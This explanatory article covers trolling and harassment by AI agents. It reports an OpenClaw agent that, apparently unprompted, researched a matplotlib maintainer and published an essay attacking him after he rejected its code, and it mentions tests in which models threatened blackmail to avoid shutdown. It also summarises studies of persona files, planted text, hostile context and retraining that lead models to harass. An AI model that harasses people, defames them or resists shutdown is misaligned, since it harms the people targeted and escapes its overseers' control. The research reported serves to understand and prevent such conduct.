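# Trolling and harassment by AI agents on online platforms

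## What trolling is, and what changes when software does it

Trolling is posting to provoke, upset or derail other people rather than to take part in their discussion. It is about as old as public online forums, and for most of that time trolls were people or, occasionally, simple programs that people had written. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, memory and a schedule so that it can act online without a person approving each step. Agents now post, reply and argue on forums and social networks. Some have insulted or harassed people, sometimes because the operator (the person or organisation that sets up and runs the agent) wanted them to, and sometimes without anyone intending it.

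### Trolling and its neighbours

Trolling is posting something to provoke a reaction, such as telling a forum of home bakers that sourdough is a hobby for people without friends and then watching the replies come in. Flaming is open insult in the heat of an argument, without bait, as when two regulars arguing about flour call each other idiots. Harassment is hostile conduct aimed at a particular person, usually repeated or coming from many accounts. For example, an account might follow one baker from thread to thread for a month and mock every loaf. In a pile-on, hundreds of strangers each leave one sneering reply under the same photograph, so the baker receives a lot of hostility even though each stranger contributed little. In brigading, members of another forum agree to go to the bakers' forum together to downvote and insult people.

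A curt post pointing out that the recipe has twice the salt it needs is disagreement rather than any of these, because it takes part in the discussion, even if it stings. Misinformation is false whatever its tone, so a kind, sincere post claiming that raw flour is safe to eat is misinformation but not trolling. The two can overlap, because false claims make good bait.

Researchers define trolling and harassment differently. In *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017) counted flaming, swearing and personal attacks as trolling. They distinguished it only from cyberbullying, which is repeated, meant to harm and aimed at particular people, whereas trolling can be a single post, have no target or even be unintentional. In *Echoes of Human Malice in Agents*, Padhi, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat flaming, insults and threats as one branch of online harassment, and persistent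 abuse, such as sexual remarks or flooding someone with messages, as another. They cite a Pew Research survey in which roughly 40% of American adults reported having experienced online harassment. According to *Multidimensionality of online trolling*, journalists tend to equate trolling with cyberbullying. A percentage for "trolling" in one study may therefore include conduct that another study counts as harassment.

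A definition of trolling based on the author's intention works well enough for people but is hard to apply when software writes the posts. An agent's operator may have wanted it to troll or may have had a quite different purpose, and nobody can tell with any confidence whether a language model is acting out of malice or amusement. The practical approach is to judge the posts by their effect on the thread, and to ask separately who, if anyone, intended that effect.

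### Toxicity scores

Much of the evidence about online hostility comes from toxicity scores, because there are too many comments for people to read. A toxicity score is a number from 0 to 1 that a classifier assigns to a text based on how rude, disrespectful or hostile it is. The usual source has been Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Perspective API's *How it Works* defines a toxic comment as one so rude, dismissive or unfair that it would probably drive somebody out of the conversation. The service will end on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

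*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which surveys 241 papers that use or study the service, explains that the score reflects the model's confidence under the assumption that half of all comments are toxic, which is true of no real forum. A score of 0.8 does not mean that a comment is twice as bad as one at 0.4, or that 80% of readers would object to it. Researchers choose a cut-off for each study to turn the score into a yes or a no. Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. When one group rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%.

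The classifier scores each text alone, without the thread, the speaker or the target, so it handles polite provocation and sarcasm badly. Hartmann and colleagues report that on tweets by members of Congress, Perspective's best F1 score against human judgements of incivility was 0.33. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms; 1 is perfect.) Newer tools have the same weakness. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of hostility over AI on Reddit, the detector missed 24 of the 112 posts that human labellers had marked toxic, and 10 of those 24 were sarcasm or mild derision. *Moderating Harm* (2025) tested GPT, Gemini and Claude on YouTube comments and found that all three missed mock praise and coded ridicule. Claude did not flag "Send this man back to Arkham", a reference to the asylum in the Batman stories. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that words like "brave" and "respect" make commercial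 moderation services more likely to rate a hateful sentence as harmless. *ToxiFrench* (2025) has a category called "deceptive benevolence", better known as concern trolling, for hostile points deliberately presented as worry for the target. This weakness matters particularly for agents, since language models write courteous prose by default.

Language models can also make the opposite error and flag comments that people consider non-toxic. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had language models label more than a million news comments that human raters had already judged. Among comments the humans called non-toxic, Claude Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. People say "you" more often deep in a thread because they are replying to someone. As a result, toxicity rises by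 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply under Haiku's labels, but falls slightly under the human labels. Any claim that threads become more toxic as they go on therefore depends on whether people or models labeled the comments.

### Affective polarization

A second measure of political hostility, affective polarization, applies to readers instead of comments. It is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. It concerns feelings rather than policy views, so two people who want the same tax rate can still regard each other as a threat. Survey researchers use a "feeling thermometer", on which respondents rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and then subtract one rating from the other.

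The University of Arizona's *Affective Polarization*, which uses data from the American National Election Studies, puts partisans' warmth towards their own party at 70.7 degrees in 1978 and 70.1 in 2024. Their warmth towards the other party fell from 48.0 to 20.6, widening the gap from about 23 degrees to about 50. Survey format affects these scores. Good Authority's *Americans' views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) gives 26 for the other party in 2024 among people who spoke to an interviewer, and reports that people who filled in the survey alone answered 6 to 8 points colder. The article also notes that these numbers don't necessarily show hatred, since the question covers only warmth and favourability.

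Experiments change thermometer ratings by small amounts. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), changing how much partisan hostility people saw in their feeds shifted their warmth towards the other party by a little over 2 degrees in either direction. That is roughly four years' worth of the national decline, averaged over 46 years. Other studies report the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), the gap fell from 53.4 to 47.2 among Democrats and from 45.1 to 39.9 among Republicans after a chatbot conversation. The two kinds of result can't be compared directly, because a change in the gap can come from either rating.

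### A short history, from Usenet to language models

Early trolling could be fairly gentle. In the early 1990s, regulars on Usenet, a network of text discussion groups older than the web, would post about a worn-out topic in earnest tones and wait for newcomers to reply seriously. Donath's 1999 essay *Identity and Deception in the Virtual Community* described trolling as a game of identity deception, played without the consent of most of the players, in which the troll passes as a legitimate member of the group. An AI account that poses as a human regular is trolling by that standard, even if its posts are polite.

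Software was involved in trolling almost from the start, in one early case by accident. In 1993 Richard Depew wrote a program to cancel abusive Usenet posts, and a bug made it reply repeatedly to its own messages. In early 1994 an account signed Serdar Argic answered every mention of Turkey with tracts denying the Armenian genocide, at more than 100 posts a day. It also replied to posts about Thanksgiving turkey. Most observers thought it was a program with some human help. The posts stopped in April 1994, when an internet provider cut off the machine they came from.

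Organised human trolling came later. *You've Been Arguing With an Internet Bot* (Fowler, 2026) describes a case from May 2016, when two Facebook pages run from Russia called opposing rallies for the same hour outside an Islamic centre in Houston. About ten protesters and more than fifty counterprotesters shouted at each other. A US senator later put the cost at $200. Over four months in 2024 and 2025, researchers in Switzerland posted AI-written comments on a Reddit forum devoted to changing people's minds, after a second program had searched each target's post history for age, gender and politics. Fowler writes that the tailored replies outscored nearly every human there and that no one noticed they were AI-written until the researchers admitted it.

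Moltbook, a Reddit-style network meant for AI agents, followed in January 2026. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts from its first 40 days for *Form Without Function* (2026). Humans can post there through agent accounts, so software did not write all of these posts unprompted.

### How an agent writes one reply

Many Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that Peter Steinberger launched in November 2025. Suppose a hobbyist sets up an OpenClaw agent to take part in the bakers' forum.

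The agent stays idle until its next scheduled run, which comes every 30 minutes in the example in OpenClaw's *Configuration*. The software then assembles a long text for the model that includes the operating rules, a checklist for each scheduled run, notes from earlier sessions and the persona file, which describes in plain language who the agent is and how it should behave. OpenClaw calls this file SOUL.md. The agent does not choose to consult it, because the file is "already there when it starts thinking", as Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* puts it. A persona file can be very short. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) prints one that researchers wrote for a security experiment, which instructs the agent to take bold stances and use confident, direct language, with "no hedging".

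The software sends all this to the model, the part that produces the words. An operator can switch models without changing the persona, and *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) lists GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek among the options. The model's first output is probably a request to use a tool that fetches the newest threads. The software fetches them and adds them to the text, which now contains both the persona and a stranger's opinion of rye flour. Both influence what the model writes next. It may write a reply, which a posting tool publishes at once. The agent may then save a line about the exchange to its memory files, and it goes idle until its next scheduled run.

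No person appears in that sequence. Under OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, an agent should ask before taking public actions that the user did not request. But the hobbyist did request posts on the forum, so the rule hardly applies to any single rude post.

The operator may not have written all of the agent's instructions. On Moltbook, each agent downloads a checklist from the site's server every half hour and follows it. Zerhoudi and colleagues tracked six changes to those instructions and found that hard limits, such as a cap on posting, altered agents' behaviour immediately. Agents ignored softer advice, such as upvoting good posts, until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist.

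### Agents beside scripts and paid trolls

The clearest difference between an agent and a script is that an agent adapts. Serdar Argic's program matched the keyword "Turkey" and could not tell the country from the food. An agent reads the thread and answers the person, as a paid troll does. The Houston operation cost $200 in advertising, but people still had to invent the pages and run them. An agent's operator pays for model calls rather than wages, and can choose a cheap model. One person can also run many agents, which can look to the target like a pile-on by many people. If the accounts have lasting identities and coordinate, researchers call them an AI swarm.

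Software's effect on persistence is less clear. An agent does not tire, and it can respond very quickly. On Moltbook, the median post drew its first comment after 55 seconds, but 91.4% of authors there never returned to their own threads. Agents given only a generic checklist therefore behave more like passers-by than like a stalker who comments on everything one person posts. An operator who wants an agent to stalk someone has to supply the target, or the memory the agent needs to keep track of one.

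An agent's purpose can be easier to trace than a human troll's motives because its instructions exist in writing. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, catalogues the files that record an agent's model, persona and scheduled tasks. But those files are in the agent's own installation, usually on a machine the operator controls, and the target sees only a username.

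### Three routes to bad behaviour

An operator may simply instruct an agent to harass someone, by writing a harasser persona, naming a victim and letting the agent run on a schedule. Padhi and colleagues simulated this with one model playing a harasser with an explicit goal and another playing the victim, for up to ten turns. The two models they tested, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old, but both produced harassment more often than not, even without being retrained to do so.

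Careless instructions can also invite trolling. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* includes the line "Have opinions", and its *SOUL.md personality guide* includes the advice "Sharp beats vague". Both are reasonable ways to make an assistant less dull. But an operator who adds a sentence about never backing down, and a checklist step to comment on three threads each time the agent wakes, has unintentionally asked for quarrels. If the Moltbook pattern for voting also holds for manners, which nobody there tested, a general instruction to be kind will affect the agent's behavior less than the step requiring three comments. The best-known attack by an agent on a person targeted a volunteer who helps maintain the plotting library matplotlib, and the agent's operator had not told it to attack anyone.

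An agent can also pick up the behaviour from what it reads. Language models tend to continue in the style of the text they are given, and for an agent on a forum, much of that text comes from strangers. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) classified 3.7% of a sample of 228,684 Moltbook posts as toxic, so an agent that read fifty of them at random would see about two toxic posts. The influence can outlast the session because agents keep notes. *Autoreflection* (2026) points out that text planted by an outsider can also steer an agent with write access into editing its own SOUL.md file, which then loads every time the agent starts.

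These routes can combine. Suppose an operator tells an agent to "be blunt", and the agent then spends a month among people who are flaming each other. Its notes fill up with old arguments, and by the end even the operator might struggle to say which sentence caused its behavior.

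## An agent that attacked a person without being told to

Matplotlib, the plotting library for the programming language Python, has about 130 million downloads a month. By early 2026, its volunteer maintainers were receiving so much poor AI-written code that they required a person who understood the code to vouch for every contribution. In February, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code anyway. When a maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the code, the agent published an essay attacking his character. Shambaugh (2026) described the incident in four blog posts titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

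### From a closed request to a public accusation

The dispute began over a small change to matplotlib. Shambaugh had noticed that the software would run slightly faster if it stacked columns of numbers with a different function. Writing up and benchmarking the idea took him longer than making the change would have, but he did it because the project reserves easy tasks, labelled "good first issue", for newcomers learning to contribute. Rathbun found the task on GitHub, where matplotlib's developers share and review code, and submitted a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer accepts or closes. Shambaugh closed it on Tuesday, February 10, according to The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026), and explained that the task was meant for human contributors.

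The agent's log of what came next, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), includes the commands it ran. Under the line "Research the target", the agent fetched Shambaugh's GitHub profile and searched for his past work on matplotlib. It found at least seven of his performance improvements that the project had accepted, including one with a 25% speed gain. Its own change had cut a running time by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, and it used the comparison to accuse him of hypocrisy.

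The essay was about 1,100 words long. It claimed that Shambaugh felt threatened by AI and was protecting "his little fiefdom", and it called his decision prejudice. Shambaugh says that it also presented invented details as fact and used personal information from elsewhere on the web to argue that he was "better than this". The agent put the essay on its public blog and posted a link under the closed pull request, addressing him by username. In its log, the agent listed next steps, including watching whether he "responds or doubles down".

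The agent targeted one named man, so its behavior was closer to harassment than to trolling, although harassment usually lasts longer. Shambaugh saw it as an attempt to bully code into widely used software. He compared it with tests at the AI company Anthropic in which models threatened to expose extramarital affairs to avoid being shut down. The comparison is imperfect because this agent published everything it had at once, rather than withholding information and demanding something in return.

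The agent later apologized on the same blog in *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (Rathbun, 2026), writing that it had "crossed a line", that its response had been "personal and unfair", and that it should have asked for clarification. The original essay stayed online, and the agent kept sending code to other projects.

Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where somebody had linked directly to its essay. His estimate is the impression of the person under attack rather than a sample, but it's plausible that readers who saw only the accusation believed it. Some of them asked why he hadn't just accepted good code. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worthwhile, so they would have rejected the change anyway. The news site Ars Technica then had to retract an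 article about the affair because it included quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up.

### The operator's account

Shambaugh had asked whoever ran the agent to get in touch, and in mid-February the operator did so anonymously, in a statement that Shambaugh's fourth post quotes at length. The operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, in an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

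The agent's job was to find bugs in open-source scientific projects, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator had also told it to schedule its own checks for replies on GitHub and to blog frequently about its work and its interactions on the site, because reading a blog was easier than getting messages. The operator supervised the agent only through replies of five to ten words. When it reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me".

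These instructions partly explain how the essay could appear without anyone approving it. OpenClaw's rule about asking before unrequested public actions gave little protection, because the operator had requested public posts about events on GitHub and had told the agent to stop asking. The agent's normal work therefore included blogging about a closed pull request, even if it didn't include attacking the person who closed it.

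The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the essay before it was posted. When the agent reported that people were responding badly, the operator said they told it only "you should act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes their conditional apology to Shambaugh: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the essay appeared. Shambaugh suspects that they were too curious about the outcome to stop the experiment. He asked them to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account then became inactive.

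### An ordinary persona file

The operator also shared the agent's persona file. It opens by calling the agent important and adds, "Your a scientific programming God!" Most of the rest is advice on tone, such as answering without pleasantries, being funny, and swearing when it suits the moment.

A few lines in the file plausibly pushed the agent towards conflict. The most likely is under the heading "Don't stand down": "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." An agent given that instruction could easily describe anyone who refuses its work as a bully. The instruction under "Be resourceful" is to search for answers first and ask only when stuck, and Rathbun searched Shambaugh's history without asking him why the task was reserved. "Have strong opinions" and "Call things out" encourage accusations rather than polite questions. Several of these lines are stronger versions of ones in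 OpenClaw's own template, such as "Have opinions".

Other lines don't fit what happened. The file makes brevity "mandatory" and calls for one sentence wherever one will do, yet the agent wrote 1,100 words. It also includes "Charm over cruelty" and, under the heading "The Only Real Rule", "Don't be an asshole." With so many instructions, it is easy to pick out the ones that match the outcome afterwards. A real test would put the same agent through the same rejection many times, with and without each line, and that would require knowing which model was running that night. Still, the pattern resembles what Zerhoudi and colleagues saw on Moltbook, where agents followed concrete steps and ignored soft advice. This agent followed the concrete instruction to blog about GitHub and ignored the soft advice not to be an asshole.

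Shambaugh was most struck that the file contained no jailbreak, meaning text designed to get a model past its safety training. Jailbreaks tend to be elaborate, with nested role-play or strings of odd characters. This file is in plain English, and Theahura, a blogger whom Shambaugh quotes, called it "a very tame configuration". Anyone could write something similar without skill or ill will, and a model provider that screens for jailbreak attempts would find nothing to block. Someone who read the file beforehand might have expected the agent to be rude, but probably not to research a stranger's life.

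How much this reveals about the models' safety training is debatable. Shambaugh argues that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a piece if asked on their websites. A commenter on his blog replied that people wouldn't ask for a hit piece but for an emotional response to discrimination, and that a model might well agree to write one. The objection is a good one, since the essay is framed as a protest against prejudice.

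### Who decided on the attack

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the essay without the operator ordering or approving it, a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. These estimates are one person's judgement, and although he is well informed, he was also the target.

Shambaugh's case that the agent acted autonomously starts with timing. Using public GitHub data, he found that Rathbun had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The essay appeared eight hours into that period, and the apology also fell within it. The agent had researched and written posts of about a thousand words back to back, faster than a person could by hand, and they contained the kind of factual errors that language models make. The operator's statement, by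 contrast, wanders and has spelling mistakes. It also uses curly apostrophes where the agent's posts use straight ones, which suggests that the operator wrote it separately in a word processor. The agent also apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if someone had been using it to troll.

Most of this evidence concerns who wrote the essay, and it makes a human impostor unlikely. It is much weaker evidence about whose idea the essay was, because an operator could have sent a one-line order at any point in the 59 hours and left almost the same traces. The operator's denial and a later GitHub comment by the agent do bear on that question. In the comment, the agent stated that it received guidance only after the incident, but it also claimed to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh advises against giving the comment much weight.

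The 75% covers two possible histories of the persona file, and Shambaugh thinks the truth is somewhere between them. In one, the operator wrote a combative file and paid little attention to the result. In the other, the agent made the file more combative over time, which OpenClaw allows. The operator claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added or changed, and mentioned that the agent had spent some of its early days on Moltbook. Some lines read like a model's prose, but the free-speech line misspells "amendment", an error language models rarely make, so a person probably typed at least that one.

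Shambaugh cites several things as evidence that the operator directed the attack: the operator's anonymity, the six-day delay before they came forward, the half-hearted apology and the attention that any OpenClaw story was getting at the time. Profit was another possible motive, because somebody created a cryptocurrency named after Rathbun an hour or two after the story took off on the forum Hacker News, though he thinks opportunists with no link to the agent were more likely responsible for that. The operator's statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the writer probably left out a "not", since the lines on either side are denials.

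The argument that a human was posing as the agent is based on the lack of any earlier attack of this type and on a Tsinghua University study, which estimated that humans posing as agents produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook. But people on Moltbook pretended to be agents for fun, so the estimate is weak evidence about a GitHub account that was submitting code through the night.

In a commentary also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do unprompted. He added that it is trivial for someone to prompt an agent to behave this way while staying in full control.

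The records available to outsiders can't establish whether the operator told the agent to attack. GitHub's activity data does not include the operator's private messages to the agent, the model in use or earlier versions of the persona file. A copy of the file on the agent's blog matches the operator's, apart from some missing lines at the end. But the operator could also post to that blog, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

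Shambaugh argues that whether someone directed the attack matters less than people think, because personal attacks now take little effort and are hard to trace either way. That seems right for the person under attack, but the distinction matters more for prevention. A directed attack calls for finding and deterring the person behind it, while an undirected one calls for safer default settings and closer supervision of agents whose operators mean no harm. The commenter who doubted the refusals complained that vagueness about who did what lets people pass off deliberate misconduct as a malfunction.

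### A cheerful bot that people experienced as a troll

An automated account can upset people without writing anything as hostile as Rathbun's essay. Weibo, a Chinese social network, runs an official account called CommentRobot that replies to users' posts. *Artificial Intelligence or Artificial Trolls?* (Sun and Fichman, 2025) analyzes 716 interactions in which people perceived the bot as trolling, taken from a source called RobertVictimsAlliance. The most common tactic was derailing, or taking the conversation off topic. The bot usually addressed individuals rather than groups, and its tone was far more often positive than negative.

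Even a positive reply can derail a thread. If someone writes about a failed exam and the bot answers with a cheerful question about lunch, that person might feel mocked, even though a toxicity classifier would not flag the reply.

The sample contains only exchanges that people already regarded as trolling, so it can't show what share of CommentRobot's replies caused trouble. It does show that people can feel trolled by an agent that lacks a combative persona like Rathbun's. CommentRobot's users felt trolled even though everyone knew who ran it, whereas Rathbun's operator hid behind a pseudonymous account.

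### How many cases there are

Nobody knows how often agents attack people without instructions. The AI Incident Database's entry for the matplotlib case, *Incident 1373* (2026), lists six reports, but four are Shambaugh's own posts and a fifth is Ars Technica's retraction notice. Even this unusually well-documented case therefore depends heavily on one witness, Shambaugh, who was good at forensics.

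Willison mentions a milder precedent from December 2025. Agents in AI Village, a public experiment in which a group of agents works towards set goals, sent prominent open-source developers unsolicited messages as "acts of kindness". The messages wasted the recipients' time but didn't attack anyone's reputation. Koebler (2026), in *There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet*, judged that by September 2026 agents had enough power and permission to be extremely annoying online, which covers far more than harassment.

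On November 14, 2026, J. Nathan Matias (2026), who researches online communities, asked on the social network Mastodon for examples of agents used for harassment and intimidation, and whether anyone was collecting them. He linked to Shambaugh's case. He expects both deliberate and unintentional harassment to become more common.

The rate of such attacks is hard to estimate because the number of attacks and the number of agents are both uncertain. In February 2026 Shambaugh estimated that hundreds of thousands of personal computers had software like OpenClaw. If his were the only case, such attacks would be very rare, but others may have gone unreported. Shambaugh recognised his attacker as an agent because he had been following OpenClaw and had experimented with similar tools. Someone else might have thought an obsessive human wrote the essay and never reported it as an AI incident. Recorded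 cases will also come disproportionately from places like GitHub, where activity is public and people know how to analyse it.

### How a case feeds the quarrel over AI

Rathbun's essay fitted into an argument people were already having. It presented a maintainer's decision about one small task as discrimination against AI contributors, and readers responded to it on those terms. Under Shambaugh's second post, one commenter told him that people who fail to embrace AI will be left behind, and punned on his surname. When an OpenClaw agent called Ember left a long, sympathetic comment, somebody replied that nobody was reading its "slop".

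*Anti-AI in the Wild* measures how hostile that wider argument is. The researchers collected 931,640 Reddit posts from November 2022 to June 2026, covering 21 communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI and four for general discussion of it. After they cleaned the data, a language model labeled 30.0% of posts in the devoted communities as toxic, compared with 4.4% in the general ones. The rate was 35.6% in pro-AI communities and 29.1% in anti-AI ones, but rates varied too much between individual communities for the researchers to conclude that either side was more toxic.

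The targets of toxic posts differed more clearly between communities. In the general communities, about two thirds of these posts attacked AI systems or the companies that make them. In the pro-AI communities, 67.2% attacked people who oppose AI, and in the anti-AI communities, 46.5% attacked people who support it. Some pro-AI users also proposed reporting opponents to Reddit's administrators or organising votes against them, and moderators of one anti-AI forum banned pro-AI users by hand while the bots that normally did it were down.

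The study covers hostility between people over AI, not attacks by agents, and it does not measure the effect of the matplotlib case. Its closest parallel is the release of GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025, when users posted huge numbers of pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Posts in the devoted communities rose by 141%, while the share that was toxic stayed between 28.4% and 32.1% from February to April, so the number of toxic posts also more than doubled. If an agent's attack on a person draws attention in the same way, it would add to the number of insults without making the average post ruder.

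## How readily language models harass when told to

Rathbun's operator denied asking for an attack, but an operator who wants one can tell an agent to carry it out. Whether the agent complies depends largely on the model. Developers train their models to be helpful and polite, and *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems* (Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos, 2025) lists excessive agreeableness as a known weakness of models used to simulate people. But in the paper's simulated forum discussions, instructions and the text of the conversation were enough to make safety-trained models persistently toxic.

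An operator can make a model more hostile by giving it a role, showing it hostile text or retraining it on abusive examples. A persona file is enough to assign a role or supply hostile text. Retraining takes more skill and requires either a model with downloadable weights or a developer that offers retraining as a service.

### Guards and prisoners

Giving a model a role can be enough to make it hostile. Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024) based *I Want to Break Free!* on the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, in which college students played guards and prisoners until the guards' abuses ended the study. In their simulation, one model played a guard and another a prisoner, and they exchanged 19 messages. The prisoner tried either to get an extra hour in the yard or to escape, while the guard had to keep order. The researchers set the guard's personality as abusive, respectful or unspecified,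 and the prisoner's as rebellious, peaceful or unspecified.

The researchers ran 2,000 conversations with five open models, but Mixtral and Mistral mixed up which character they were playing in most of theirs. The researchers excluded those two models and the other failed runs, which left 993 conversations from Llama 3, Command R and Orca 2. A classifier then scored every message for toxicity.

Toxic messages appeared even when both personalities were blank. The guard's personality made the most difference. Compared with a blank guard, an abusive one raised the share of toxic messages in a conversation by 25 percentage points, and a respectful one lowered it by 12. A rebellious prisoner added about 10 points. The share of the guard's own messages that were toxic was about 7 points higher with a peaceful prisoner than with a blank one. Hostility mostly stayed level or peaked early and then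 faded. One agent's hostility rarely predicted the other's next message.

Even when the guard's personality was left blank, however, the model still had instructions to control a prison, and its training data presumably includes plenty of cruel guards from history and fiction, so the character was not neutral. The same model might behave quite differently as a home baker. The effect of the guard's personality seems more likely to carry over to forums, since a persona file mostly describes personality.

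### Imitating real users

Examples of someone's writing can have a stronger effect on a model than a label. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had models imitate 1,186 real users of the social network X who had posted about the 2024 US presidential election. Each model answered a post that the real user had also answered, so the researchers could compare the two replies. They tested a larger and a smaller model from each of the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families, and counted a reply as toxic if Perspective API scored it above 0.6.

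All six models wrote few toxic replies when they received only a number for the user's political leaning, from −1 for strongly Democratic to +1 for strongly Republican. Toxic replies were more common when the models received the user's name, profile text and 30 of the user's posts. About 5% of the real users' replies were toxic, and Google's two models exceeded that rate.

The models also tended to be ruder than the particular people they were imitating. Nudo and colleagues ranked the toxicity of each generated reply as a percentile of the 30 posts in the prompt. If a model reproduced a user's usual range, its replies would be spread evenly across the percentiles and average around the 50th. For nearly all the models, the replies clustered higher, and Gemini's clustered at the 100th, meaning they were at least as toxic as the most toxic post in the prompt.

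The researchers call this pattern "generative exaggeration", and it affected more than rudeness. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as the real users did. When it imitated politically neutral users, the share of its posts that were neutral fell from 71% to 13% once it had their posts to copy. The models seem to exaggerate whatever is most distinctive about a person. An operator who gives an agent a few dozen posts from a sharp-tongued columnist to make it witty could therefore end up with an agent that is nastier than the columnist.

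Besides adding rude examples, the second condition supplied a name and a profile and left out the explicit political leaning. A cleaner test would give the models the same users' posts with the hostile ones removed. The study also covers only single replies about American politics, where people are ruder than they are about everyday topics. Agents that read each other's posts pose a separate problem, because they get hostile examples without anyone choosing them.

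### The Online Harassment Agentic Benchmark

Padhi and colleagues told a model to harass a particular person in their Online Harassment Agentic Benchmark, which neither of the previous two studies did. They started with real abusive posts from Twitter and Instagram and had a chain of models turn them into invented private-message conversations between a harasser and a victim. These conversations supplied the opening messages for the tests, the hostile examples, and the retraining data.

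In each test, the harasser agent had a goal such as frightening the victim agent, and the two talked for up to ten turns. A judge model then labelled each turn as a refusal or as one or more of eight kinds of abuse: flaming; insults; threats or blackmail; cursing or exclusion; sexual harassment; attacks on race, culture or sexuality; attacks on intelligence; and flooding the victim with repeated messages.

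The success rate is the share of conversations in which the harasser produced abuse. The success rate and the refusal rate can add up to more than 100%, because a model can refuse once and write an insult later in the same conversation. Padhi and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash in several set-ups.

| Set-up | Llama: success | Llama: refusals | Gemini: success | Gemini: refusals |
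|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role and goal only | 63.8% | 10.6% | 39.4% | 24.7% |
| Hostile dialogue added to the context | 64.2% | 10.6% | 99.6% | 8.0% |
| Planning before each reply (two versions) | 57.3–61.1% | 11.3–12.6% | 81.4–98.5% | 16.9–26.1% |
| Retrained on abusive dialogue (four versions) | 95.8–96.9% | 1.1–1.4% | 94.6–99.4% | 4.7–5.7% |

Retraining raised Llama's success rate from around 60% to around 96% and almost eliminated its refusals, while hostile dialogue in the context had little effect. Gemini complied less readily than Llama when given only a role and a goal, but hostile dialogue alone raised its success rate from 39.4% to 99.6%, leaving almost no room for retraining to increase it further.

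The paper's abstract gives a different impression of Gemini. It reports success rates of 98.46% before retraining and 99.33% after it, but these come from just one of the planning set-ups. It also puts refusals at 1–2% for both retrained models, although the detailed results show about 5% for Gemini. The result for hostile dialogue is probably more worrying than the retraining results, because it required no access to the model's weights and because agents on forums routinely accumulate old conversations in their memory files.

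### Why insults got through

Most of the abuse was fairly generic. Retrained Llama produced insults in 85–88% of conversations and flaming in 81–85%, but sexual harassment in only about 1%. Attacks on race, culture or sexuality appeared in 25–41%. Padhi and colleagues suggest that developers have focused their safety training on sexual and racial abuse, which carries the greatest legal and reputational risk, and have done less to prevent ordinary abuse. They add that insults are easy to write, since calling someone pathetic requires no facts or planning.

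That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Almost any abusive message counts as an insult, including a racist one, whereas sexual harassment fits only some of the invented scenarios. A harasser mocking somebody's hair, for example, has little reason to bring up sex. To separate a model's reluctance from the demands of the scenario, researchers would have to request each kind of abuse equally often and compare the refusals. The protection against racial abuse was also less durable than the explanation might suggest. Racial abuse appeared in about 9% of Llama's conversations before retraining, so retraining multiplied its frequency by roughly three to five, while the frequency of insults less than doubled.

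### How the abuse developed

Retrained Llama became more abusive as a conversation went on. When it also had hostile dialogue in its context, insults appeared in 42% of first turns, 67% of third turns and 68% of fifth turns. Without retraining, Llama's rate fell from 41% to 12% and then 13%, which Padhi and colleagues attribute to refusals and changes of subject. Abuse also peaked early in many of the prison conversations. Gemini's rate rose even without retraining, from 48% to 71% and then 73%, when its context included hostile dialogue. With only a role and a goal, its rate on those turns stayed between 8% and 13%.

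The second and fourth turns in these set-ups contain far less abuse, probably because they are the victim's turns. In the study's chart, each model's trend line runs through only its two most abusive turns, which makes the escalation look smoother than it was.

Some of the abuse in the first turns may have come from the script. Each conversation opened with a message from the invented dialogues, in which the harasser always speaks first, and Llama's first-turn insult rate was almost identical with and without retraining. If the script did supply some of the insults, the 57–64% success rate for ordinary Llama is too high, especially since its insults mostly disappeared after the first turn. But the first-turn rates in some other set-ups were much lower, so the script can't explain all of the abuse.

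### How far to trust the benchmark

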